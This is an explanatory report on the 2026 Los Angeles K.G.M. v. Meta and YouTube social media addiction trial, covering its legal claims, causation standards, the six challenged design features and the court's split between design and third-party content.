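# Design features and evidence at the 2026 Los Angeles trial against Meta and YouTube

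## The lawsuit, the parties and what had to be proved

*K.G.M. v. Meta* is a California lawsuit over whether the companies behind Instagram and YouTube injured a young user by the way they designed and ran the platforms. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent and failed to warn of a danger, and awarded the plaintiff $6 million in total. This was the first social media addiction case in the United States to reach a jury, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), an announcement by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the plaintiff.

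### The parties

The plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M., is from Chico in northern California. She sued in July 2023, at 17, and was 20 when the jury decided her case. She began using YouTube at 6, Musical.ly (the app that became TikTok) at 10 and Snapchat at 11. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using Instagram at 9, while *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) puts her age at 11. Both ages are below Meta's minimum of 13 for an account. She claimed that the platforms hooked her as a child and that this contributed to her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

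She sued Meta, which owns Instagram; Google, which owns YouTube; ByteDance, which then ran TikTok; and Snap, which makes Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The form on which jurors later divided responsibility listed only Meta and YouTube.

Mark Lanier, a Texas trial lawyer, led K.G.M.'s team in court. Joseph VanZandt is co-lead lawyer for the families and others suing the companies in the wider litigation.

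### One judge and thousands of suits

California can group related suits before a single judge. The social media injury suits went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court as coordinated proceeding JCCP 5255. In May 2023 the plaintiffs filed a 300-page master complaint with the allegations common to all of them. Each plaintiff or family also filed a short-form complaint identifying the claims they adopted, the platforms used and the injuries. This lets the judge decide shared legal questions once. Kuhl's first major ruling in the proceeding, *Social Media Cases* (2023), dealt with the master complaint and three short-form complaints. K.G.M.'s was not one of the three, but Kuhl later applied the same conclusions to her case.

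There were too many suits to try one after another in a reasonable time, so Kuhl selected three bellwether cases, test cases tried first to show how juries may respond to similar claims. The plaintiffs were K.G.M. and two others who appear in the record as R.K.C. and Moore. A bellwether verdict does not decide any other suit, but it shows both sides how jurors respond to the evidence and how much they think the injury is worth. Before the trial, Courthouse News' *Social media companies face LA trial* (2025) reported that, in theory, the first three judgments would form the basis for settling the rest.

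Counts of the other pending suits differ. In March 2026, Michigan Public linked the trial to about 2,000 other pending suits by parents and school districts. That same week, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that thousands were pending, including hundreds in California. In June, *Meta and Google lose their bid for a new trial* (Drecksler, 2026) cited a Reuters figure of more than 3,300 in California state court alone. New filings may explain some of the gap. Some of it probably comes from differences in which suits were counted, since a separate group is pending in federal court in northern California. The June figure is the most recent and has the clearest scope.

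### How product liability dropped out

Four of the thirteen claims in the master complaint treated the apps as defective products. Two of those four rested on strict liability, which helps plaintiffs because they must prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The companies filed a demurrer, a motion to dismiss claims on the ground that the law offers no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. On 13 October 2023, Kuhl dismissed all four product claims but let a claim of ordinary negligence proceed.

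Kuhl reasoned that platforms are not tangible and do not much resemble the intangible things that courts have been willing to treat as products. The plaintiffs had cited a 1985 California decision about air navigation charts. A chart with a mountain missing is wrong in the same way for every pilot, whereas the plaintiffs' own master complaint described algorithms that analyze each user and adjust the experience to keep that person watching. The plaintiffs also noted that the companies call their apps "products". Kuhl replied that a company's choice of word does not determine whether something is legally a product.

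Kuhl also saw a problem with the tests for a design defect. California juries judge a design by asking whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Both tests depend on people agreeing about what the product is for. A lawn mower is for cutting grass, but people may use a social media site to see pictures of their grandchildren, find customers or collect comments on a photograph. Kuhl could see no single expected function by which to judge whether a site was defective. She compared applying product law here to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

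She thought the allegations fitted negligence far better, because they described a course of conduct in which companies deliberately shaped what minors experienced to lengthen their use and sell more advertising. Negligence depends on what a company knew and what it could have done differently, so internal documents and executives' testimony carry more weight than they would under strict liability. Press accounts often blur the distinction between the two claims. Michigan Public, for example, described the jurors' task as partly a matter of "defective design", but no question on the verdict forms mentions a defect.

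The failure-to-warn claim took longer to reach a jury. The plaintiffs first pleaded it as a product liability claim, so it failed along with the other product claims. In January 2024 several of them, including K.G.M., pleaded it again as a "non-product" claim but alleged no facts to support it. Kuhl found this inadequate in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024) and gave them leave to amend.

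By the autumn of 2025, K.G.M. had two claims left, negligence and negligent failure to warn. All four companies asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl denied every request. She had already rejected the companies' main argument from Section 230, the federal law that bars treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. On the warning claim, the companies argued that no warning would have helped, since K.G.M. had not read the terms of service. Kuhl pointed to an expert's opinion that a useful warning would be large and prominently placed. She also cited testimony from K.G.M.'s mother, who said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the harms. Whether to believe that testimony was a factual question for a jury.

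| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Plaintiffs file the master complaint |
| 25 July 2023 | K.G.M.'s suit begins |
| 13 October 2023 | Kuhl dismisses the product liability claims and lets negligence proceed |
| 27 March 2024 | Kuhl sends the failure-to-warn claim back for amendment |
| 5 November 2025 | Kuhl denies summary judgment to all four companies |
| Before the trial | Snap and TikTok settle |
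| February 2026 | Lawyers for K.G.M., Meta and YouTube argue before the jury; Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testifies |
| 25 March 2026 | The jury returns its verdict after more than 40 hours of deliberation |

Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), and both appealed.

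### What the jurors had to decide

To prove negligence in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to use due care and breached it, and that the breach was the legal cause of the injury. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that one did. She started from section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. An appeals court had recently applied the section to a scooter rental company after a pedestrian tripped over one of its badly parked scooters. Kuhl held that it also requires platform owners to take ordinary care not to harm users through the design or operation of their platforms. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose, but she saw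 no case for one here.

Breach and cause went to the jury. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) have the same seven questions. Two concern negligence: whether the company was negligent in the design or operation of its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five make up failure to warn, and K.G.M. needed a yes to each of them:

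1. The company knew, or reasonably should have known, that the platform's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable manner.
2. It knew, or reasonably should have known, that users would not realise the danger.
3. It failed to warn adequately.
4. A reasonable platform designer or operator in similar circumstances would have warned of the danger or explained how to use the platform safely.
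5. The failure to warn or instruct was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.

Because the list includes "should have known", K.G.M. had to prove only that a reasonable company in Meta's or YouTube's position would have realised the platform was dangerous, not that anyone there actually believed it was. The two claims were independent. Jurors who found no negligence still had to answer the warning questions, so she could have lost on design and won on warnings.

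She had to prove that each point was "more likely to be true than not true", the ordinary civil standard as reproduced in California Business Lawyer's *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200* (2023). This is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who could not decide either way had to treat the point as unproved. Punitive damages carried a heavier burden, as the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, oppression or fraud.

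Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree. The state constitution requires agreement from three-quarters of a civil jury, as the California Supreme Court explained in an opinion available on FindLaw. Jurors vote on each question separately, and under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5017. Polling the Jury* (2025), the nine who agree can differ from one question to the next.

### Cause

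California's usual test of causation is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Suppose a contractor leaves a trench unlit at night, and a cyclist swerves around it and is hit by a driver who is looking at a phone. The cyclist would not have been hit if the trench had been lit or the driver had been watching the road. The contractor's carelessness and the driver's are both substantial factors. A companion instruction from the Judicial Council of California (2026) adds that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

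The word "substantial" is misleading, because the state's courts have held that even a very minor force counts if it actually causes harm. But under an optional last sentence in the standard instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. This limit does not apply where two independent causes were each enough to cause the harm alone.

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life. Proving that her home life had harmed her would not by itself have cleared Meta, because her home life and Instagram could both be substantial factors. The argument worked only if it left jurors unpersuaded that Instagram had added to the harm. Making an existing problem worse also counts as causing harm. When ByteDance objected before trial that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she used TikTok, Kuhl answered that her later use might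 still have contributed to or increased them, and that a jury should decide whether it had.

K.G.M. had to show both general and specific causation. General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. A drug may be able to damage the liver, for example, even though a given patient's liver failed for another reason. In the Los Angeles Superior Court ruling that sent the case to trial, Kuhl relied on the opinion of an expert witness, Dr. Bagot, that features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without the viewer choosing it, could cause the types of harm K.G.M. alleged. For specific causation, Kuhl relied on K.G.M.'s testimony that autoplay had contributed to her addiction and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression.

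The companies contested both general and specific causation. They disputed general causation by arguing that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. A study of thousands of teenagers may help to settle that question without showing anything about K.G.M. They disputed specific causation, where the evidence is one person's history, by saying that her own therapist never recorded social media as a factor. The verdict forms do not separate the two. On causation, jurors decided only whether each company's negligence, or its failure to warn, was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M., and a yes presupposes general causation.

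## The design features her lawyers targeted and how each one works

At trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed six features: infinite scroll, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations, notifications, likes and beauty filters. According to Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury*, Judge Kuhl had ruled that the companies could be liable for these six features. The companies could not be liable for the online bullying K.G.M. suffered, which Kuhl treated as third-party content.

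Mark Lanier compared these features mostly to gambling and food. In his opening statement on 9 February 2026, he asked jurors to imagine a slot machine that fits in a pocket, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). In his closing argument on 12 March, he asked, "How do you make a child never put down the phone?" He then likened Instagram's endless scroll and YouTube's autoplay to free tortilla chips at a restaurant, as *Closing arguments begin in landmark social media addiction trial* recounts. People eat the chips because they are there, even though nobody ordered them.

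Short-form video also came up at the trial, though it is a format that combines several of the six features. Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts are endless feeds of brief clips that software selects and the viewer swipes through. Lanier argued that the companies had added vertical video feeds to compete with rivals such as Snapchat, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Age checks were less prominent. Before the trial, Google listed a failure to impose "stricter age restrictions" among the acts K.G.M. blamed on YouTube, but age checks are not on Courthouse News' list. Parental controls came up mainly as evidence of what Meta knew, because Lanier said an internal Meta survey had found that they made little difference.

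The table shows where each feature appears. Most of its dates come from *Expert Report of Drew P. Cingel, Ph.D* (2025). Cingel, who studies media and adolescents at the University of California, Davis, wrote the report for plaintiffs in the wider litigation. It sets out their theory of each feature in detail but does not record what this jury heard.

| Feature | Instagram | YouTube | Alleged effect on the user |
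|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Main feed, from 2016 | Shorts | There is no point at which to stop |
| Autoplay | Videos in the feed, from 2017 | Next video, from 2015 on desktop and 2016 on mobile | Watching continues without a decision |
| Recommendations | Main feed and Reels | Suggested videos and Shorts | The next item is uncertain but promising |
| Notifications | Yes | Yes | They call the user back to the app |
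| Likes | Yes | Yes | Posting and checking bring approval |
| Beauty filters | Photo filters from 2010, augmented reality from 2017, third-party effects from 2019 | Shorts, though her lawyers focused on Instagram | Users compare themselves with altered faces |

Before the trial, Meta asked Kuhl for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features or warnings. She refused in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), because California procedure does not let a judge decide part of a claim at that stage. In answer to Snap, she added that harms from different features of the same platform are not separate claims. The jurors therefore considered each company's design as a whole. YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, still distinguished its features from Instagram's. KEYT quoted him as telling jurors, "What applies to Meta, I don't think that necessarily applies to YouTube."

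### Infinite scroll and autoplay

Facebook's news feed once stopped after a fixed number of posts, and the user had to click a button to reach the next page. Infinite scroll removes the button and loads more posts as the user moves down. According to Cingel, Facebook introduced it in 2010 and Instagram in 2016. The click took almost no effort, but it created a pause in which someone might notice the time and stop. Cingel argues that losing that pause matters more for adolescents, because their self-control is still developing and they badly want to keep up with their friends.

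The accounts a person follows publish only so much in a day, so Instagram keeps the feed endless by adding recommended posts from accounts the person does not follow. Instagram once showed the message "you're all caught up". Later it placed suggested posts at the bottom of the feed, and people could keep scrolling. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, described this change in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Béjar is a critic of the company, but any user could have seen the change on the screen.

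Autoplay works differently on the two apps. On YouTube, another video starts when the current one ends, and YouTube launched the feature switched on by default. On Instagram, a video in the feed starts as the user scrolls to it. YouTube's version probably lengthens sessions more, because a viewer who does nothing goes on to another video, whereas an Instagram user still has to scroll. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* summarises the plaintiff's complaint as autoplay "without a new user decision".

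Li had a strong answer on infinite scroll. He told jurors that K.G.M. spent an average of 1 minute 14 seconds a day on Shorts and, over five years, an average of 29 minutes a day on YouTube as a whole (Huamani and Ortutay, *Google lawyer on YouTube*, 2026). If both averages cover the same period, Shorts made up about 4% of her viewing. An average can hide weeks of heavy use, but a figure this small is weak support for a claim about endless scrolling, so the case against YouTube had to rely more on its other features.

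K.G.M.'s YouTube use peaked in 2014, when she was 8, and Li said it had waned by the time many of the disputed features existed. "You can't get addicted on something that didn't exist," he told the jury. Cingel's dates support him on autoplay, which arrived on desktop in 2015 and on mobile in 2016. Autoplay therefore cannot explain the year in which she used YouTube most. It could still have affected her later, lighter use, and she testified that it had contributed to her addiction.

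The same check helps Meta much less. K.G.M.'s ages when she sued and at the verdict mean she was born between July 2005 and March 2006. By Cingel's dates, she was about 10 when Instagram added infinite scroll and about 11 when it added autoplay. If she joined at 9, neither feature can explain her first months on the app, but both were there for nearly all of her adolescence.

Li also told jurors that users could disable or modify every YouTube feature Lanier had challenged. "If you don't like it, turn it off," he said. This is a fair reply to an adult who finds autoplay annoying, but it is weaker for a child, who may not know that a feature on by default can be turned off. K.G.M. testified that she tried to set limits on her YouTube use but "it wouldn't work", according to Fortune (2026).

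### The recommendation loop

Recommendation software decides which posts and videos a person sees, and in what order. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues explain how in *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (2026), a primer for judges that appeared during the trial. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, paid for the work. That is a reason for caution about its legal proposals, but its account of the mechanism is conventional. The software repeats four steps:

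1. It collects signals about the user. Likes and comments count, and so do pauses, scrolling speed and rewatching. The platform adds demographic details and interests it has inferred.
2. A model compares these signals with patterns across millions of other users and predicts how likely this person is to engage with each available item.
3. The software ranks the items by that prediction and fills the feed.
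4. The person's reactions become new signals, and the predictions change.

Suppose a 12-year-old opens a video app. The software estimates a 30% chance that she will watch a makeup tutorial to the end, 25% for a football clip and 20% for a cookery lesson, so it shows the tutorial first. She watches it twice, perhaps because she liked it and perhaps because her brother interrupted her. The estimate for makeup videos rises to 40%, so the next batch includes more of them, which gives the software more chances to record her interest in makeup. The football clip moves down the order, so she has fewer chances to show that she would have enjoyed it just as much. A real system combines far more predictions, but a small early difference can still lead to a feed full of makeup videos that she never asked for.

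The software ranks by expected engagement, so this can happen without anyone at the company preferring makeup to football. Costello and colleagues trace that choice to advertising, because more time in the app means more ads shown and more data about what each person responds to. They also point out that the software can treat an incidental or fleeting signal as a preference. Someone who pauses over a video because it upset her may get more like it.

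Cingel lists previous searches, likes and other interactions among the possible inputs for feeds such as Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. For Shorts, he also lists demographics, how long a person watches and what the person does outside YouTube.

Lanier's slot machine comparison fits this feature best. A gambler keeps playing because the next spin might pay, and a user keeps swiping because the next video might be very good. A technology law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) lists "deliberately unpredictable rewards" among the features K.G.M. blamed. The rewards are unpredictable, but the mechanism alone doesn't show that this is deliberate. A slot machine's maker sets the odds so that most spins lose, whereas a ranking system puts the item with the best prospects at the top and disappoints the user when its prediction is wrong. A feed would be unpredictable even if the company wanted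 users to like every video. Proof that a company wanted the unpredictability would have to come from its documents or staff.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reported that YouTube denied designing its features to be addictive. Li compared the service with Netflix and said that people mostly watch YouTube on their televisions. Both defendants presented their platforms as tools that help struggling young people find community and a creative outlet. Recommendations are useful because no one could browse everything on YouTube or Instagram, but a platform can also help people find things through search or show posts in chronological order. The need for some kind of selection therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about ranking by engagement.

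### Likes and notifications

Users like a post with a single tap, and the total is usually visible to the person who posted and everyone else. Lanier called the like a "chemical hit" that teenagers come to crave when they want their peers' approval, according to Egypt Independent. In his account, teenagers post, check for likes, and post again to get more.

Likes also affect what other people see, because the ranking software tends to move posts with many likes up the feed. An ordinary user therefore sees mostly unusually popular posts. Cingel quotes a Meta estimate that people's own posts get, on average, about 5% as many likes as the posts in their feed. At that rate, a girl who gets 10 likes from her classmates would be scrolling through posts with around 200. She may conclude that she is unpopular even if her classmates like her.

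Of the six features, only notifications reach people who have closed the app. Some announce a message, a new post, a comment or a like, and others remind people that they have not visited for a while. Platforms can choose when to send them and to whom. Béjar told Scientific American that companies pick notifications "for the rate at which they bring people back into the app". Cingel cites company documents on the timing of notifications at Meta and YouTube.

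The features reinforce one another. A like produces a notification, the notification brings the user back, and the feed then has no obvious stopping point. California Insider's *Young Plaintiff Testifies in Landmark Trial* reports K.G.M.'s testimony that notifications drew her back for "that rush", even in the middle of the night, and that autoplay or infinite scroll then kept her there for hours.

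Before the trial, her side had focused more on notifications than on the like count. When Snap cited a federal decision protecting the display of like counts, Kuhl answered that the plaintiffs based liability on notification features that allegedly manipulated how long they spent on a platform, not on that display. Lanier went further with the jury and attacked the like button directly.

Li's general answer, that people can turn features off, is strongest for notifications. Most people want to know when a friend has written to them, and anyone can silence notifications and still use the app. On likes, he cited the plaintiff's own expert, Dr. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who testified for K.G.M. about addiction. Bagot had said in a 2020 lecture that YouTube seemed to have a "net positive" effect on children because it did not require "social validation". That describes a child who only watches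 videos, but K.G.M. also posted them and used YouTube partly to seek approval. According to Lanier, she had posted 284 videos by the time she left elementary school. Luciano-Adams reported that she also opened over 24 Instagram and YouTube accounts to give herself likes.

Neither side clearly benefited from the features being common across the industry. Cingel found infinite scroll and push notifications on the platforms of all four companies K.G.M. sued. Kuhl reasoned that expert testimony about features TikTok shared with other apps was directly relevant to whether those features cause such harm, so evidence about one platform could support the case against another. But shared features also make blame harder to divide. If four apps send notifications to one phone, it is hard to tell how much lost sleep Instagram caused. Under the substantial factor test, K.G.M. did not have to establish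 Instagram's exact share.

### Beauty filters

The complaint about filters concerns how young people see their own faces and bodies, since filters have little to do with keeping people on a feed. Instagram has offered filters that change the look of a photo since it began in 2010. In 2017 Meta added augmented reality effects, which lay computer-generated changes over the picture, and in August 2019 it let outside developers publish their own effects. Many effects that imitated cosmetic surgery followed. These filters can narrow a nose, sharpen cheekbones or slim a waist, and the platforms do not require users to disclose them.

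A person using a filter compares her face in the mirror with an improved version of it, and her followers compare themselves with a face that does not exist, often without knowing it. Cingel argues that both comparisons are worse during puberty, when bodies are changing quickly and young people are already preoccupied with how they look. Users can choose whether to apply a filter but not whether other people's photos are filtered, so an off switch is a less complete solution for filters than for notifications.

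K.G.M.'s lawyers claimed that beauty filters on Instagram had led to her body dysmorphia, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta, YouTube created addictive digital casinos*. She posted hundreds of photos with the filters. Doctors diagnosed her with body dysmorphia when she was 13, which would have been between the summer of 2018 and the spring of 2020. The 2017 effects were available before then, so they could have contributed to the condition. The outside developers' effects may have arrived too late to help start it, although they could have made it worse.

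Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told jurors that K.G.M.'s sister had been hospitalized with an eating disorder before K.G.M. developed body dysmorphia. That offers another explanation for K.G.M.'s distress about her appearance, but it does not rule out the filters, which may most affect girls who already worry about their looks.

### What a safer design would have looked like

Because K.G.M.'s case was for negligence, she did not have to prove that a safer design for Instagram was possible, as some tests for a defective product require. Safer alternatives still mattered, because failing to take an easy precaution is good evidence of carelessness.

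The proposals on the plaintiffs' side would mostly change defaults or restore stopping points. Cingel wanted time controls on by default for adolescents and criticised the companies for moving slowly on them. He also pointed to Meta researchers' recommendation to hide like counts. After the verdict, Scientific American suggested similar changes, including autoplay off by default, fewer notifications and less aggressive recommendations for younger users.

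In a separate case against Meta, eighteen state attorneys general went further and asked a court to block young users' access at night and during school hours, switch off infinite scroll and autoplay for them, and disable filters that enhance their looks, according to *Instagram and YouTube owners built 'addiction machines', trial hears*. K.G.M.'s jury was not deciding whether to order these changes, but the request shows that the features are specific enough to name in a court order.

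None of these changes looks technically difficult. Li's argument that viewers can switch off YouTube's features implies that the company could have shipped them switched off. For Instagram, *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability* (Ratcliff, 2026) points to the restricted accounts that Meta now gives to minors, which have stricter privacy settings, limits on messaging and fewer algorithmic recommendations. Meta introduced them too late to affect K.G.M.'s childhood, but they show that it can run a different version of the app for young users. The main cost of the changes is commercial, because the features that keep people scrolling also bring in advertising and return visits.

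Ratcliff concedes that showing a feasible alternative existed does not prove it would have prevented a particular teenager's illness. Schmidt pressed this point in closing, asking the jury, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" The question was effective, but it relied on the wrong comparison. K.G.M. claimed that Meta should have designed and run Instagram with reasonable care, not that it should never have offered the app. The closer comparison is between the Instagram she used and one with, say, default time limits and no beauty filters. In one respect that comparison is harder for her, since a milder Instagram would have changed less in her life than no Instagram at all.

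## How the court separated design from content

Almost everything K.G.M. watched and read on Instagram and YouTube came from other users. Section 230 and the First Amendment make it hard to sue a company over such material. Meta and YouTube invoked both at every stage, and if either had covered the whole case, there would have been no trial. Judge Kuhl let the case go ahead by separating harm caused by how a platform works, the only kind for which the companies could be liable, from harm caused by what it shows.

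### What the two laws protect

Congress passed Section 230 partly to overrule a New York decision against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy had moderated its message boards to keep them family-friendly, and the court held that this made it a publisher, liable for whatever it failed to remove. The ruling meant that a service took on more legal risk by moderating than by removing nothing. Under Section 230, no online service shall be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides.

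Kuhl (2024), in *Defendants' Motion to Strike Third-Party Misconduct and Online Challenge Allegations*, set out how courts have read those words. A platform is not liable for deciding what to publish or take down, or for making minor edits. It can be liable for its own speech, and for breaching a duty unrelated to publishing even if the injury would not have happened without a user's post.

One of Kuhl's examples was a federal appeals case about a woman with a profile on a website whose operator allegedly knew that the site was being used to find rape victims and did not warn her. The court let her sue over the missing warning, even though her profile was third-party content and she would not have been found without it. In another case, a California court held that Amazon had to post a legally required warning about products containing mercury, even though outside sellers had listed them.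 Kuhl also quoted a case about holiday rentals, in which the test was whether the duty would "necessarily require an internet company to monitor third-party content".

The First Amendment is broader in one way, because it protects a company's own expression as well as other people's. Meta relies on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026) quotes. The Court held that the protection extends to "compiling and curating others' speech" when the government orders a business to carry messages it would rather leave out. It added that social media platforms are protected to the extent that they create "expressive products". If a feed is such a product, a jury that awards damages over the way Meta arranges it may be punishing speech.

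### Which allegations survived in July 2024

Kuhl decided in October 2023 that Section 230 did not bar some of the plaintiffs' theories, including one based on infinite scroll. Her July 2024 ruling separated design from content in more detail. It concerned seven other complaints, six alleging sexual exploitation and one alleging harm from viral "challenge" videos, but Kuhl later referred Meta back to it in K.G.M.'s case. The companies asked her to strike ten groups of allegations. She deferred the failure-to-warn group because the plaintiffs were still amending that claim. The table shows how she ruled on the rest.

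| Allegation | Can it support liability? | Kuhl's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not removing child sexual abuse material, or giving users poor ways to report it | No, struck out | Keeping or removing users' posts is publishing |
| Recommending dangerous videos to minors, and videos of children to predators | No, struck out | A binding California decision protects recommendations of third-party content |
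| Private and disappearing messages | No, but kept as background | These are choices about how to publish |
| Weak age checks, and accounts public by default | No, but kept as background | A 2009 California decision about MySpace bars such claims |
| Adding a minor's location to posts | Yes | The company creates the location information by tracking the phone |
| Suggesting strangers to minors as "friends" | Yes | The suggestion is the company's own speech |
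| Letting strangers send minors money or virtual gifts | Yes | Payment is not publication |

The second row mattered most for K.G.M. In *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), a California appeals court held that Section 230 protected YouTube when it recommended scam videos. Kuhl called the judges who disagree with that view "well-respected" and their reasoning persuasive, but as a trial judge she had to follow the appeals court.

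The plaintiffs had tried to avoid *Wozniak* by citing a case about Snapchat's Speed Filter, which printed a user's speed on a photo. Two boys died in a crash minutes after one of them used it. The federal appeals court let their parents sue because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything that users posted. Kuhl answered that the filter itself had encouraged dangerous driving, whereas in the challenge cases the danger came from the videos.

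Because of the age-check ruling, stricter checks were not among the six features at K.G.M.'s trial. Kuhl kept the age-check allegations only because they might help show why other conduct, such as providing inadequate parental controls, was careless.

Kuhl's distinction between design and content is not always easy to follow. She treated disappearing messages as a publishing decision protected by Section 230, yet she had already allowed a claim over infinite scroll. Snap could stop messages from disappearing without changing their content, just as Instagram could make its feed finite without changing the posts. The best explanation is that the harm from disappearing messages comes from what predators send, while infinite scroll allegedly harms users whatever the posts contain. That distinction is defensible, but it depends on whether scrolling actually has that effect. Judges also disagree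 about where the line falls. The judge handling the separate federal suits had allowed a claim over poor tools for reporting abuse material, but Kuhl struck out the equivalent claim in California.

### Her central step in November 2025

When Meta asked for summary judgment against K.G.M., it argued that infinite scroll could not be the basis of a claim because it only led her to more content. Judge Kuhl rejected that argument in a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling in November 2025, and the whole trial depended on her reasoning. She wrote that a feature may have "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful", but that this does not rule out liability for harm arising from the feature itself. Under this reasoning, the feature and the content can be separate causes of harm.

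She drew on the mercury and holiday-rental cases. Courts have repeatedly ruled that a platform is not immune merely because the claim would not exist without third-party content. Instagram would not have hurt K.G.M. if it had no posts, but under those decisions that fact alone does not protect Meta.

Kuhl then considered whether K.G.M. had any evidence that the features had harmed her. She had testified that infinite scroll did. Meta did not dispute that she had said so or object to the testimony, which was enough to leave the question to a jury. Meta also pointed out that she chose Instagram over Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Kuhl accepted that this might be relevant, but her reason for joining did not settle why she stayed on the app so long.

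The judge treated the First Amendment defence in much the same way. In January 2025 she had already refused to compare endless scroll to a publisher's choice of what to put in a compilation. She wrote that the plaintiffs' claims concerned features that affect how people use a platform "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". Google also raised both defences, and she gave the same answer.

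Kuhl ruled on whether a jury should hear the case. She did not decide that the features had hurt K.G.M., and one person's belief that a feature harmed her is modest evidence. Kuhl left Meta free to tell the jury that the content was to blame.

### What the jurors could count

Kuhl applied this reasoning in the jury instructions. Calvert (2026) quotes the main ones in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*. Jurors could not hold a company liable for "allowing any third-party content to appear on its platform" or for recommending such content to K.G.M. They could hold it liable only if a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation harmed her, and negligence in that design or operation was a substantial factor in the harm.

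The word "recommending" is hard to reconcile with the Courthouse News report, which lists the companies' algorithms among the things for which Kuhl said they could be liable. The two are consistent only if jurors treated the recommendation system as a device for holding attention and ignored the content it selected. That distinction is hard to apply because the system holds attention through the content it selects.

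Autoplay is an easier example. Suppose a 12-year-old girl watches a dance video on YouTube at 11 p.m. Autoplay starts another video, in which a fitness influencer ridicules her own old photos, and then six more like it. The girl falls asleep at 1 a.m., and the next day she is exhausted at school and disgusted with her body.

A juror following the instructions could not blame YouTube for hosting or picking the influencer's videos, but could consider that each one started without the girl choosing it, at an hour when she might otherwise have stopped. This causes lost sleep and, over months, might cause a habit she cannot control. Seven football clips in place of the influencer's videos could have kept her up just as late, so her tiredness does not depend on what the influencer said.

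Her disgust does depend on the content of the videos. But without autoplay she might never have seen them, so by Kuhl's reasoning autoplay could still be one of the causes. A cautious juror would leave the disgust out, because the instruction required harm from the design and the disgust seems to have come from the videos. Another juror could reasonably decide that autoplay contributed. Jurors did not have to divide the harm this way on the verdict forms, so there is no way to know how they handled it.

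At trial, Kuhl mostly kept evidence about features apart from evidence about how the companies police posts, a separation that MLex, a legal news service, described as a "wall". With the jury out of the room, she told the defence lawyers that if they presented evidence of the companies' content practices, K.G.M. could try to counter it. Jurors might then become confused and find the companies liable for "insufficient content restrictions". The separation probably gave Meta and YouTube less room to describe their efforts to remove harmful posts, and K.G.M.'s lawyers less room to attack those efforts.

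Jurors did hear about the content K.G.M. had seen on the apps, because it bore on the cause of her problems. After the trial, Meta argued that the evidence had repeatedly tied her mental health problems to this content and not to features such as autoplay, according to Jones (2026), in *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The content could help only the companies, who would win if jurors decided that posts alone had harmed her. Jurors could not hold the companies liable for failing to remove those posts.

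### An Instagram full of drying paint

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt and has long defended Section 230, thinks the distinction between design and content doesn't hold up. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What...* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it or sue. He concludes that the features are harmless in themselves and matter only because of the posts they deliver, so a claim about the features is really about the posts.

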